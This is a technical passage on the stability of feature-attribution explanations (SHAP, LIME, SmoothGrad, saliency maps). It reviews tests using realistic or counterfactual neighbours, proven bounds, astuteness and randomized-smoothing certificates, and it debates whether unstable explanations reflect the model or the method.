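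## SHAP shifts between realistic neighbouring records

A search for input changes that destabilise an explanation can easily produce impossible records in tabular data, such as an applicant with 1.3 children or a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A lender might reasonably not care if an explanation changes only at such records. Several recent studies therefore measure how much attributions change between a record and realistic neighbouring records.

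### Rules for a plausible neighbour

A realistic search needs a separate rule for almost every column. The table gives some for an invented loan applicant.

| Column | Value | What the search may do |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 30 | Nothing, if the experimenter holds age fixed |
| Years employed | 8 | Move in whole years, up to age minus 16 |
| Children | 1 | Move in whole numbers |
| Income | \$48,000 | Move in steps scaled to the spread of incomes, within the observed range |
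| Housing | Rents | Swap to another category |
| Loan amount | \$12,000 | Move in scaled steps |
| Loan as a share of income | 25% | Nothing directly; the program recomputes it |

Software usually stores a category such as housing as several columns of zeros and ones. Changing these columns separately can produce a record of somebody who both rents and owns, so the search has to switch one column off whenever it switches another on.

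A common way to scale each change is to divide it by the column's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. This fails in a column such as capital gains, where most people have zero, because the deviation is then also zero.

Dependence between columns is the hardest part. A programmer can write a rule that calculates the loan share from two other columns, but most dependences are only tendencies. For example, very few 22-year-olds have an income of \$300,000, but it is possible. One solution is to compare only real records, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did with the COMPAS defendants. The alternative is to generate new records that resemble the data.

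The effect of an impossible value also depends on the model. If a tree splits at 2.5 children, a record with 2.06 children gets the same scores as one with 2. But if the tree splits at 2, a drop from 2 to 1.99 crosses the split and can change the explanation.

### Counterfactuals as neighbours

Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, take their neighbouring records from counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is an altered record that would get a different decision, for example the same applicant with \$3,000 less debt. They generate the counterfactuals with DiCE (diverse counterfactual explanations), an open-source program.

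For a record $x$ and a desired outcome $y$, DiCE looks for $k$ altered records $c_1,\dots,c_k$ that minimise a loss, which *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives as

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \text{yloss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k \text{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\,\text{diversity}(c_1,\dots,c_k).$$

The first term penalises records that do not get the desired outcome, the second penalises distance from $x$, and the third rewards variety. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the distance as the sum of the changes, each divided by the column's median absolute deviation. DiCE can also create new records with a genetic search or pick real ones from the data. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) uses both methods. The loss has no term that penalises unlikely combinations of values, so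 how realistic a new record is depends on the user's constraints.

The stability test has four steps:

1. Run DiCE on each record with several random seeds.
2. Pool the counterfactuals, remove duplicates and keep the $K$ nearest to the record.
3. Compute SHAP scores for the record and for each counterfactual, using the same background records and the model's log-odds.
4. Measure how far each feature's score moves, and summarise the movements as an instability score for the record.

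Käsbohrer and her colleagues applied it to four tabular fairness benchmarks. The models were a logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) and decision trees, including boosted and bagged versions. They compared stability between groups of people within each model and looked at which features most often drove the shifts.

Sharing the background records removes one of the two sources of noise that Hwang and colleagues found in SHAP. Using log-odds throughout puts all the models on a common scale, which the network-security comparison of random forests with XGBoost lacked. But a fully grown single tree often returns a probability of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite, so the experimenter has to cap them, and the cap affects the size of the shifts.

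Keeping the nearest counterfactuals matters because DiCE's defaults favour diversity over proximity. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) lists default weights of 1.0 for diversity and 0.5 for proximity. With those defaults, 96 to 99 per cent of the counterfactuals on the Adult census data were unique and valid, but not necessarily close to the original records. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) reports Gower distances of 0.211 to 0.249 on Adult for DiCE and a similar program, NiCE. Gower distance averages the changes over all columns, counting a changed category as 1 and a numerical change as a fraction of the column's range. In a table with 14 columns, one changed category gives 0.071, so these distances are roughly equivalent to three changed categories. Pooling several runs and keeping the nearest counterfactuals should shorten the distance, but the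 pairs are still unlikely to be as close as the two loan applicants whose debts differed by \$2.

Even when two neighbouring records are realistic, both their SHAP scores can also depend on the model's output for impossible records. When SHAP fills in absent features from a background record, it can give a 22-year-old student a pensioner's work history.

### How much of the shift is a correct response

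Counterfactuals are meant to change the prediction, so their SHAP scores normally have to change too. Suppose the model gives an applicant a repayment probability of 0.38 and gives the counterfactual 0.55. The log-odds rise from −0.49 to 0.20, so the sum of the SHAP scores must rise by 0.69. If the score for debt rises by 0.90, the score for income rises by 0.09 and the score for missed payments falls by 0.30, the absolute changes add up to 1.29, of which the changed prediction requires only 0.69.

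Logistic regression makes a useful baseline. Its log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so with a shared background the SHAP scores behave as in any linear model. Between a record and its counterfactual $x'$, the score for feature $i$, which has weight $w_i$, moves by

$$\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)=w_i(x'_i-x_i).$$

The shift comes from the features that DiCE changed, with each change multiplied by the feature's weight. The test counts this shift as instability, although it is not a fault in the explanation. For the other models too, a ranking of the least stable features will partly reflect which columns DiCE tends to change. It would help to report the shift beyond what the change in log-odds requires, or to repeat the test on neighbours that keep the original class.

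### Differences between groups of people

If SHAP scores are less stable for one group, its members get less reliable reasons for decisions about them, even if the decisions are equally accurate. Käsbohrer and colleagues propose measuring this difference in stability as part of a fairness assessment, without altering the trained model.

Explanations can shift more in one group than in another because its members are farther from the decision boundary. Suppose a logistic regression rejects two groups of applicants whose average log-odds are −0.5 and −1.5. A counterfactual has to reach about 0, so the scores must move by at least 0.5 on average in the first group and 1.5 in the second. The second group then looks three times less stable, even though the model's explanations are perfectly regular. Käsbohrer and colleagues report each record's distance to the boundary alongside the shifts, which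 helps readers spot this. Comparing members of the two groups who are equally far from the boundary would be a stronger check.

Small groups are another problem because sparse data contain fewer plausible neighbours. The study therefore also reports coverage and the effective $K$, which matter when a record has fewer than $K$ usable counterfactuals. If many members of a minority have no usable counterfactuals, the group's average describes only its more typical members.

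According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Artelt and Hammer (2021) found that minority groups received less robust counterfactual explanations. A slight error in such a person's record could make the recommended change insufficient to reverse the decision. This finding concerns advice on what to change, and SHAP scores for the same people could behave differently.

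### Holding the confidence nearly still

A stability test can avoid most of the problems caused by changed predictions if it rejects neighbours that change the prediction. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) did this for models that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. The test used 50 benign records and 50 attack records, each with 39 features.

For each record, Tolay generated ten candidates by adding noise to nine continuous columns, such as traffic rate and average packet size. Tolay scaled the noise to 1 per cent of each column's interquartile range, the width of the middle half of its values. Flags, protocol types and counts stayed fixed. The program clipped extreme values and accepted a candidate only if the class stayed the same and the model's confidence moved by at most 0.05. It kept up to five candidates per record.

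The table gives averages over records. Jaccard similarity is the number of features in both top fives divided by the number in either, so replacing one of the five gives 4/6, or 0.67. Relative change is the total movement of the scores compared with their size.

| Model | Top-5 Jaccard | Rank correlation | Relative change | Relative change, benign records | Relative change, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
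| Decision tree | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

For XGBoost, the median pair had a Jaccard similarity of 0.67, meaning that the two records' top five features differed by one. These are exact TreeSHAP scores, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference. Cutting the input noise to a quarter, from 2 to 0.5 per cent of the interquartile range, lowered the relative change in XGBoost's scores only from 0.22 to 0.17, as one would expect if the scores jump at thresholds.

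The comparison between models is less secure because the limit of 0.05 applies to probabilities, while TreeSHAP explains XGBoost in log-odds by default. A fall in confidence from 0.999 to 0.96 is within the limit, but in log-odds it is a fall from 6.9 to 3.2. XGBoost's scores would therefore have to change by at least 3.7 in total, while a forest's scores, which are in probabilities, would have to change by only 0.039. Some of the extra change in XGBoost's scores could be a correct response to a changed output.

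The neighbours are also less realistic than the rules suggest, because the rules treat each column separately. Three of the nine columns are the minimum, maximum and average packet length. In a flood of identical packets, all three values are the same, so a little noise can put the average above the maximum. Floods account for most of the attacks in the raw data, so this might be one reason attack records drifted more than benign ones, although Tolay did not test it.

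### Neighbours that follow the data

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, preserve some of the dependence between columns by moving each record slightly towards a real one. They first group similar records into clusters of about ten and pick the most central record, or medoid, of each. To make a neighbour, they choose a medoid $x^M$ from a nearby cluster and set every numerical column to

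$$\tilde x=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,x^M,$$

with $\alpha$ usually around 0.05. Each categorical column copies the medoid's value with a small probability, typically 5 per cent.

A step from a 25-year-old with 2 years in work towards a medoid aged 45 with 22 years in work gives an age of 26 and 3 years in work, so the two columns rise together. But the same step from no children towards two gives 0.1 children. Categories can also clash because each is copied separately. In the Adult data, a woman's record could get the relationship "husband" while its sex column stays "female".

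The study tested neural networks on eight data sets, using integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. It left out SHAP and LIME because of their known instability, so its results can guide the choice of neighbours but don't show how SHAP behaves. For each record, the researchers averaged the rank correlations between its attribution and those of about 100 neighbours with the same predicted class. They called a record robust if this average was at least 0.80 and similar records also tended to score that high. If only the first condition held, they called it uncertain.

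When the researchers merged the three methods into one ranking, 63 per cent of the Adult test records were robust, 7 per cent uncertain and 30 per cent not robust. The figures for a bank's marketing data and for home-equity credit applicants differed by no more than about two percentage points. The results can depend heavily on how the methods are combined. Only 7.5 per cent of white wines were robust with the merged ranking, compared with 56.5 per cent when the researchers averaged the scores.

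Stability was higher for neighbours that followed the data than for those made with random noise. Vascotto and colleagues take this to confirm a property they had required of any good measure. But the neighbours that followed the data may also be closer to the original record. A random flip always changes a category, while copying a value from a medoid often changes nothing, because the record may already have that value. Smaller distances alone would give higher correlations, so a fair test would compare neighbours at matched distances.

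The researchers also checked whether unstable explanations went with disagreement between three networks trained on the same data, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. With the merged ranking, data-following neighbours gave a higher AUC than random ones on five of the seven data sets where the networks ever disagreed. More realistic neighbours are not always more informative, though, since random neighbours did clearly better on Adult, at 0.83 against 0.70.

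### Noise in business records

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, start from the errors that businesses expect in their data, such as rounded incomes and late updates. They add noise of 3 per cent to numerical columns and leave categories alone. The prediction is free to change. For each of 100 records per test, they average over 20 noisy copies to get a credibility index:

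$$\mathrm{CIES}(x)=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right).$$

The weights $w_j$ are proportional to 1 for the top feature, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. An index of 0.90 means the weighted scores moved by an average of 10 per cent of their original size.

The researchers used data on telephone customers, German credit applicants and employees who might resign. They also computed the local Lipschitz ratio for the same noisy copies and converted it to $1/(1+\text{ratio})$, so that higher values mean more stability in every column of the table. The table's values are averages over all three data sets.

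| Model | Credibility index | Index with equal weights | Ratio score, average of 20 copies | Ratio score, worst of 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.927 | 0.899 | 0.921 | 0.839 |
| CatBoost | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.494 | 0.307 |
| LightGBM | 0.863 | 0.803 | 0.280 | 0.144 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.766 | 0.291 | 0.159 |

CatBoost and LightGBM are boosted tree ensembles like XGBoost. CatBoost is almost as stable as the forest by the index, but far less stable by the ratio. Văduva and colleagues say this is because the ratio picks up volatile features near the bottom of the ranking. That can't be the main reason, since giving every feature the same weight lowers CatBoost's index only from 0.924 to 0.892. Units are a likelier cause, because the index cancels the difference between probabilities and log-odds while the ratio keeps it.

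Converting the scores back to ratios gives a rough comparison of the average and worst case within each model. For all four models, the worst of the 20 copies had a ratio a little over twice the average. But 20 random draws are a very light search for the worst case.

The noise also resembles real business errors less than its description suggests. The published algorithm rescales the columns, then adds noise in proportion to each value. If the rescaling sets a column's average to zero, as is common, a person with a near-average income gets almost no noise, while a person two standard deviations above the average gets noise of 0.06 standard deviations. The noise will hardly ever produce a count that is off by one, which is the researchers' own example of a real error.

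Stability fell most after the researchers balanced the classes in the training data, where only 16 per cent of the employees had left. They used SMOTE, which creates artificial records by interpolating between real ones. The index fell from 0.936 to 0.700 for LightGBM and from 0.936 to 0.772 for the forest. One possible reason is that interpolation fills whole-number columns with fractions. Trees can then place thresholds so close to a whole number that even slight noise moves a value across them. LightGBM's 0.700 is an average. The index for individual employees ranged from 0 to 0.89, and a value of 0 means that the explanation moved by at least its own size.

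### Average neighbours and worst neighbours

The four tests differ in what they hold fixed and how they summarise the result.

| Test | Neighbours | Prediction | Summary for each record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Käsbohrer and colleagues | Nearest $K$ counterfactuals | Class normally changes | Combined shift in the SHAP scores |
| Tolay | Noise on nine continuous columns | Same class, confidence within 0.05 | Average over up to 5 neighbours |
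| Vascotto and colleagues | Small steps towards real records | Same class | Average over about 100 neighbours |
| Văduva and colleagues | Noise on numerical columns | Free to change | Average over 20 neighbours; maximum only for the ratio |

None of these tests searches for the largest shift. Even the counterfactual test selects neighbours by their distance from the record, not by how far the explanation moves. An average can also hide bad cases. If 85 of a record's 100 neighbours have a rank correlation of 0.95 with the original and the other 15 have a correlation of zero, the average is 0.81, which is above the 0.80 threshold. On photographs of faces, a genetic search regularly found changed explanations that random noise would almost never produce, and these tests don't rule out similar results for tabular data.

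A worst-case search could apply the same realism rules and report the maximum instead. Its maximum could not exceed that of an unrestricted search with the same budget, because it would search only a subset of the same records. The difference between the two would show how much of the instability depends on records that break the rules.

Such records do reach working models, however. A clerk can type an extra zero into an income or enter a date of birth in the wrong field, and an applicant can put anything on a form. Unless the software checks for impossible combinations, the model will score the record, and the bank may send an explanation based on it.

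## Bounds and certificates on how far an explanation can move

A search that finds only small changes in an explanation may have missed larger ones, as random sampling did on photographs of faces. A proven upper bound guarantees that no allowed input can change the explanation by more than a given amount.

An upper bound can be correct but far too high, so it is most useful alongside a search. For the Shapley values of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with a zero baseline, the pair of inputs in the first section had a change-to-distance ratio of 1, and the theorem below gives an upper bound of 2.83. The true maximum, which can be worked out by hand for a model this simple, is 1.14.

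### Methods that remove features

SHAP, LIME and several other methods hide some of the features, fill the gaps with other values and see how the output changes. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a bound for the whole family. For Shapley values the argument has three steps:

1. Assume that the model is smooth everywhere, so that its output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between any two inputs.
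2. Hide the same features in both records and fill them with the same values. The two outputs still differ by at most $L$ times the distance.
3. A Shapley score is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most $2L$ times the distance. For $d$ scores together, the limit is $\sqrt d$ times larger.

The result is

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

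The second step works if the filled-in values come from a fixed baseline or from the whole data set. Some versions of SHAP instead draw values that fit the visible features. If income is hidden, for example, they use the incomes of people with similar debts, so a small change in debt also changes the incomes they fill in. $L+2BM$ then replaces $L$, where $B$ is the largest possible output and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the hidden features changes with the visible ones.

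Lin and colleagues tested the bound on a logistic regression with four standardised features, two of them correlated. The weights behind the data were 5, 0, 3 and 1. A logistic curve has a slope of at most ¼, so $L=\sqrt{35}/4$, or about 1.48. With $B=1$, the formulas give these limits on the ratio:

| Correlation | $M$ | Limit, fill-in independent of the record | Limit, fill-in that fits the record |
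|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 5.9 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 5.9 | 18.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.99 | 5.9 | 45.8 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.9 | none |

All the changes Lin and colleagues measured stayed below the limits. At a correlation of 1, the measured changes were finite even though the formula gives no limit. The researchers attribute this to a loose inequality in the derivation of $M$. Because they used random perturbations, the true maximum is probably higher than what they measured.

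Even a bound of 5.9 is weak. Two sets of four scores between −1 and 1 can never be more than 4 apart, so the bound adds nothing for records more than 0.68 apart. For a linear model with 13 equal weights, the bound is 26 times the true maximum.

The bound is more useful as a guide to training, since a smaller $L$ should give more stable scores. Lin and colleagues trained networks on 4,898 white wines with 11 features and computed Shapley values from all 2,048 feature subsets. More weight decay, which tends to lower $L$, made the scores change less for every method they tried of filling in removed features, and it hardly affected accuracy. On Imagenette photographs, heavy weight decay also stabilised the scores but could make the network less accurate.

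The theorem assumes exact averages over the filled-in values. If SHAP draws 100 new background records for each input, the paper's formula guarantees each average only to within 0.27, at 95 per cent confidence with $B=1$. This error does not shrink as the inputs move closer together. If both inputs use the same 100 records, the error disappears and the original bound holds.

LIME fits the same framework, but its limit depends on how it weights the subsets. Lin and colleagues show that its default weights approach those of two simpler methods whose limit is also $2\sqrt d\,L$. Their analysis leaves out LIME's bins. Khan and colleagues point out that these bins can make LIME's scores jump no matter how smooth the model is.

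### Astuteness

A single steep region anywhere makes $L$ large for the whole model. Khan and colleagues therefore replace the guarantee for all pairs with a probability. They define the astuteness of an explanation method as

$$A_{r,\lambda}=P\big(\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\le\lambda\|x-x'\|\;\big|\;\|x-x'\|\le r\big),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are random records from the data. In words, it is the share of close pairs whose ratio is at most $\lambda$. An astuteness of 0.99 leaves 1 per cent of close pairs with no limit at all, so it does not bound the worst case.

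Khan and colleagues' theorem for SHAP assumes that, for a share $1-\alpha$ of close pairs of inputs, the model's output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between them. SHAP's astuteness at $\lambda=2\sqrt d\,L$ is then at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta \ge \alpha$. The guarantee is useful only if $\beta$ is close to $\alpha$, and they argue that this holds when records with features set to zero are very rare in the data.

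That condition seems backwards. This version of SHAP sets hidden features to zero, so its scores depend on how the model behaves at the zeroed records. The rarer those records are in the data, the less $\alpha$ reflects the model's behavior there. A model could be smooth at every real record but erratic at the zeroed ones, and its SHAP scores would then be unstable. The result holds if the model is also smooth at the records SHAP creates.

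In the experiments, measured astuteness was above the predicted minimum for all 28 combinations of model and data set. For SHAP, the average gap ranged from 4 to 76 percentage points. But $r$ was the median distance between training records, so half of all pairs counted as close. The results therefore describe how explanations vary across much of the data and have little bearing on nearly identical applicants.

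Khan and colleagues also propose using astuteness to choose between explanation methods. For a neural network on the COMPAS data, LIME had an average astuteness of 0.52 over a range of $\lambda$, and SHAP had 0.28. The comparison is fair only if the two methods produce attribution scores of similar size, because halving every attribution score halves the ratio of explanation change to input change, which raises astuteness without improving the explanation.

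### SmoothGrad and continuous LIME

The curvature bound for plain gradients requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes, which a ReLU network does not have. SmoothGrad's averaging smooths out the network's kinks, so its bound needs only a limit on the size of the gradient.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same limit applies to Continuous LIME, the simplified LIME from the first section, which fits a linear model to equally weighted copies of the record with Gaussian noise added. With infinitely many noisy copies, it gives the same scores as SmoothGrad. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, the score for feature $i$ is the covariance between that feature and the output, divided by $\sigma^2$.

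Their Theorem 2 states that if the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, the ratio never exceeds $G/(2\sigma)$. This constant is too small. The gradient of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has length 1, so with $\sigma=0.1$ the limit would be 5, but the linear fit in the first section had a ratio of 5.6. The proof loses a factor of two when it converts the area between two bell curves into a standard measure of distance, which is half that area. Computing the area exactly gives a limit of

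$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{G}{\sigma}\approx\frac{0.80\,G}{\sigma}.$$

No smaller constant works for every model, because $f(x)=|x|$ reaches this one at zero.

For the logistic regression above, $G$ is 1.48. The limit is 12 with $\sigma=0.1$ and 1.2 with $\sigma=1$, compared with 5.9 for SHAP. The limit does not grow with the number of features. Raising $\sigma$ lowers it only because the explanation then describes a wider region. On standardised data, $\sigma=1$ makes the noise in each feature as large as that feature's spread across the whole data set.

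Agarwal and colleagues used $\sigma=1$ in their main experiments, on data about Polish companies and online shoppers. They compared each record with ten random neighbours and found that the largest change in its attribution scores approached zero as the number of noisy copies grew, which is unsurprising with such heavy smoothing.

The bound also holds only for infinitely many noisy copies. With 50 fixed noise draws, the SmoothGrad map of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ jumps by 0.028 whenever one copy crosses the diagonal. So small a jump hardly matters to a reader, but its ratio to the distance between the two inputs is unbounded, because inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close.

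### Which bounds fail for trees

The bound for SHAP and other removal methods fails for tree ensembles because their outputs jump, so there is no finite $L$. Astuteness can still be high for trees, but a guarantee would cover only pairs of inputs where no jump interferes, including jumps at the records that SHAP fills in. Khan and colleagues did not test tree models.

The theorem that SmoothGrad and continuous LIME agree also fails for trees, because SmoothGrad returns only zeros while continuous LIME responds to the jumps in the tree's output.

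Continuous LIME still has a bounded ratio for trees, because moving the record shifts the bell curve of noisy copies smoothly even if the model's output jumps. With infinitely many copies, the ratio is at most $0.48/\sigma^2$ for any model with outputs between 0 and 1. This limit is 1.9 for $\sigma=0.5$ and 48 for $\sigma=0.1$.

Exact Shapley values with a fixed background have a different guarantee. Since they stay constant between thresholds, the distance to the nearest threshold is a safe radius, which is quick to compute but usually tiny. If each of 13 features runs from 0 to 1 and has evenly spaced thresholds 0.01 apart, the nearest threshold is on average about 0.0004 away.

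### Certifying pixels by vote

Adding noise and counting votes gives a guarantee that needs no assumption about the model. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply this to saliency maps. Earlier certificates, they note, gave one similarity score for a whole image, whereas theirs covers each pixel separately. It works as follows:

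1. Choose a percentage $K$. Label the highest-scored $K$ per cent of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
2. Add Gaussian noise to the image 100 times, with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.15$ in every pixel value, and compute a new labelled map each time.
3. For each pixel, count how many maps gave it each label.
4. Certify the pixel's majority label if a statistical test shows that it would win more than a share $\tau=0.75$ of all possible votes. Otherwise, abstain.

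The guarantee holds for any change to the image with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)=0.15\times0.674\approx0.10,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Changing the image by a length $s$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $s$. A label with a share $p$ of the votes must keep at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-s/\sigma)$ of them, whatever the network does. A share of 75 per cent can fall to 63 per cent at a distance of 0.05 and to just over 50 per cent at 0.10, so the majority cannot flip within the radius.

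The guarantee is that a certified pixel's majority label cannot change between important and unimportant at a neighbouring image. Anani and colleagues describe it as keeping the certified label unchanged, which is slightly too strong. A pixel with 76 per cent of the votes could drop to 51 per cent at a neighbouring image, where the same procedure would abstain.

With 100 draws, a single pixel needs at least 89 votes to pass the test at the paper's error rate of 0.1 per cent. No method certified anything when the researchers raised $\tau$ to 0.95, because even a unanimous vote is not enough evidence at that threshold. A label with a true share of exactly 95 per cent would win all 100 votes about 0.6 per cent of the time, which is above the allowed error rate.

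### Twelve methods compared

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks, including a vision transformer. They computed maps for the input pixels and for the network's last spatial layer, and enlarged the layer maps to the size of the image. The table shows the share of pixels certified on ResNet-18.

| Methods | How they score | Input pixels | Last layer |
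|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation | Gradients | About 0 | Highest, but the maps are nearly constant grids |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Gradients | About 0 | Higher than at the input |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Passes the output back layer by layer | Second highest | Higher than at the input |
| CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Layer-CAM | Weight the network's internal feature maps | Low | High, especially Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM |
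| Occlusion | Slides a mask over the image | Low | High |
| RISE | Averages over thousands of random masks | Highest | High |

A map can have a high share of certified pixels and still be uninformative, as the grids show. So Anani and colleagues also arranged four photographs in a square and checked whether the pixels certified as important lay in the correct photograph. The grids did no better than chance. LRP, RISE and Occlusion were almost perfect on input pixels when $K$ was 10 per cent.

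Small values of $K$ can make the certified share misleading. If a map were pure noise and $K$ were 10, every pixel would get the label "unimportant" in 90 per cent of the votes. That exceeds the 75 per cent threshold, so with enough draws the method would certify every pixel as unimportant. The share certified as important is more informative.

The near-zero result for integrated gradients is compatible with the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, in which it was the hardest method to attack. Noise of 0.15 in each of 150,528 values has a total length of about 58, and a pixel must keep its label under most such noise before the certification method certifies it against a change of only 0.10. A pixel's label may therefore still be stable within that radius even if it doesn't get a certificate.

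### How small the radius is

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 spread evenly over a photograph alters each value by 0.00026, or about a fifteenth of one brightness level out of 255. Rounding an image to whole brightness levels typically produces a change of length 0.44, which is outside the certified radius. The largest changes Ghorbani and colleagues allowed, 8 levels per value, can reach a length of about 12 for a photograph of this size, roughly 120 times the certified radius, so the certificates cover hardly any of the changes used in the attacks.

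More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder for the network to recognise. Anani and colleagues also tried radii of 0.17 and 0.22, and most methods certified fewer pixels.

The amount of computation depends on the attribution method. A certified gradient map takes 100 passes forward and back through the network. RISE runs the network on 6,000 masked copies for each map, so 100 noisy maps require 600,000 runs for one photograph. Anani and colleagues limited their tests to 100 photographs because of this sampling.

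### What labels leave out

The certificate covers only the majority labels over noisy images, so an attacker may still be able to manipulate the original map. Labels also discard the size of each score. With $K=50$, the highest-scored pixel and one just above the median are both labeled "important", so the top pixel could lose most of its score without any label changing.

Repeating the vote with $K$ at 50, 25, 10 and 5 per cent recovers part of the ranking, and all four votes can use the same noisy maps. On a photograph of a fish, the certified LRP map covered the whole fish at 50 per cent and highlighted the eye at 5 per cent. The method will usually abstain on pixels close to each cut-off, because a little noise pushes them across it.

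This loss of detail can help when only the order matters. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$, the gradient and the Shapley values both rank the larger input first, so both would give the same votes for the top feature. With $\sigma=0.15$, $x_1$ gets 52 per cent of the votes at $(1.00,\,0.99)$, so the procedure abstains. At $(1.00,\,0.80)$ it gets 83 per cent, and with enough draws the procedure certifies $x_1$ as the top feature. The nearest point where the order flips is 0.14 away, outside the certified radius of 0.10.

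### From pixels to columns

The voting argument also applies to tabular data. For example, a lender could make many noisy copies of an applicant's record, compute SHAP scores for each copy, and count how often debt was among the top two features. This would work for tree ensembles because the guarantee does not depend on smoothness, and TreeSHAP is fast enough for thousands of copies. The method would also work with LIME and its bins, although LIME's random sampling would add noise to the votes.

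The radius also allows larger changes to individual features in a table. If 13 columns are standardised, a radius of 0.10 allows one column to move by a tenth of its standard deviation, or all 13 to move by 0.028 standard deviations each. If incomes have a standard deviation of \$30,000, the certificate would cover a \$3,000 difference in income between two otherwise identical applicants, far more than the \$100 difference in the loan example.

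Categorical and whole-number columns are the main obstacle, because adding Gaussian noise to them would create impossible records, whose explanations would be counted in the votes. A lender could leave the noise out of those columns, but the certificate would then cover only changes to the other columns. To cover a changed category, the lender would need noise that swaps categories at random and a different formula for the radius.

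## What an unstable explanation says about the model, and whom it can mislead

A search or a certificate measures how much an explanation can change, but not whether it should have changed, and researchers disagree about that.

Arguments for stable explanations usually start with two similar people. Khan and colleagues describe two patients with the same symptoms, similar backgrounds and the same diagnosis, and argue that a clinician would expect similar factors to lie behind both predictions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue more technically that an explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant there. They add that if people want to use a simple explanation to predict the model's output for slightly different inputs, it has to hold for those inputs too.

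Ghorbani and colleagues, who built the attacks, also gave the best-known reply. They write that a saliency map measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input. An attack changes the input, and the new map correctly measures the sensitivity at the new input. If the two maps differ, the network is fragile rather than the maps. *ExSum* (2022) makes the same point about decision trees, where a correct explanation can differ on either side of a split, as it did for the two loan applicants whose debts differed by \$2.

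This reply works for some methods and not for others. LIME's bins can reverse the sign of a score for the model $f(x)=x$, which behaves identically on both sides of the bin edge, so the method is responsible for the reversal. The method is also responsible when two SHAP runs on the same record disagree, which can happen even though neither the model nor the input has changed.

One way to tell whether instability comes from the model or the explanation is to test each explanation against the model at its own point. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1.00,\,0.99)$, the gradient $(1,0)$ predicts that raising $x_1$ by 0.005 will raise the output by 0.005 and that raising $x_2$ by 0.005 will do nothing. Both predictions are right, and so are the reverse ones at $(0.99,\,1.00)$, so the model's behaviour did change between the two points. But the result depends on the size of the change tested, because the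 gradient can be wrong about larger changes. Raising $x_2$ by 0.05 at the first point raises the output by 0.04, where the gradient predicts no change.

### Tracing the model or understanding the world

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object in the picture and partly on background noise, with the noise mattering more in some images than in others. Someone debugging the classifier needs the explanation to show the noisy pixels. But to understand both the classifier and the phenomenon it models, a person needs to see the features it uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model itself.

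An explanation that is more stable than the model leaves out some of what the model does, so a reader who takes it for a full account of the model will be mistaken.

Hancox-Li argues that because measurements have finite precision, an explanation that changes when the input varies within the margin of error probably does not describe a real pattern. This matters most when people take an explanation as a justification. An applicant refused credit expects the reasons to reflect something true about borrowers, such as that people who repaid past loans tend to repay new ones. Hancox-Li also disagrees with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola about debugging. An unstable explanation may be enough for checking a model's arithmetic, but a developer who wants to improve the model needs to know which patterns are real.

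Stability under small input changes is not enough for this. Hancox-Li also wants equally accurate models to give the same explanation, and cites work by Dong and Rudin on predicting reoffending where they don't. Among models of nearly equal accuracy, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. Even if each model's explanations were perfectly stable, the reasons a defendant got would depend on which model the developer happened to pick.

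### An attempt to separate the method from the network

Kiourti and colleagues try to settle the question of blame by measurement. They argue that most tests of explanations borrow their altered images from attacks on predictions, so the results partly reflect how fragile the network is. Their remedy is to count images as similar only if they meet the limit on the class score from the first section. With $F_y(x)$ for that score, the images similar to $x$ are

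$$S=\{\tilde x:\ |F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\ \ \|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho\}.$$

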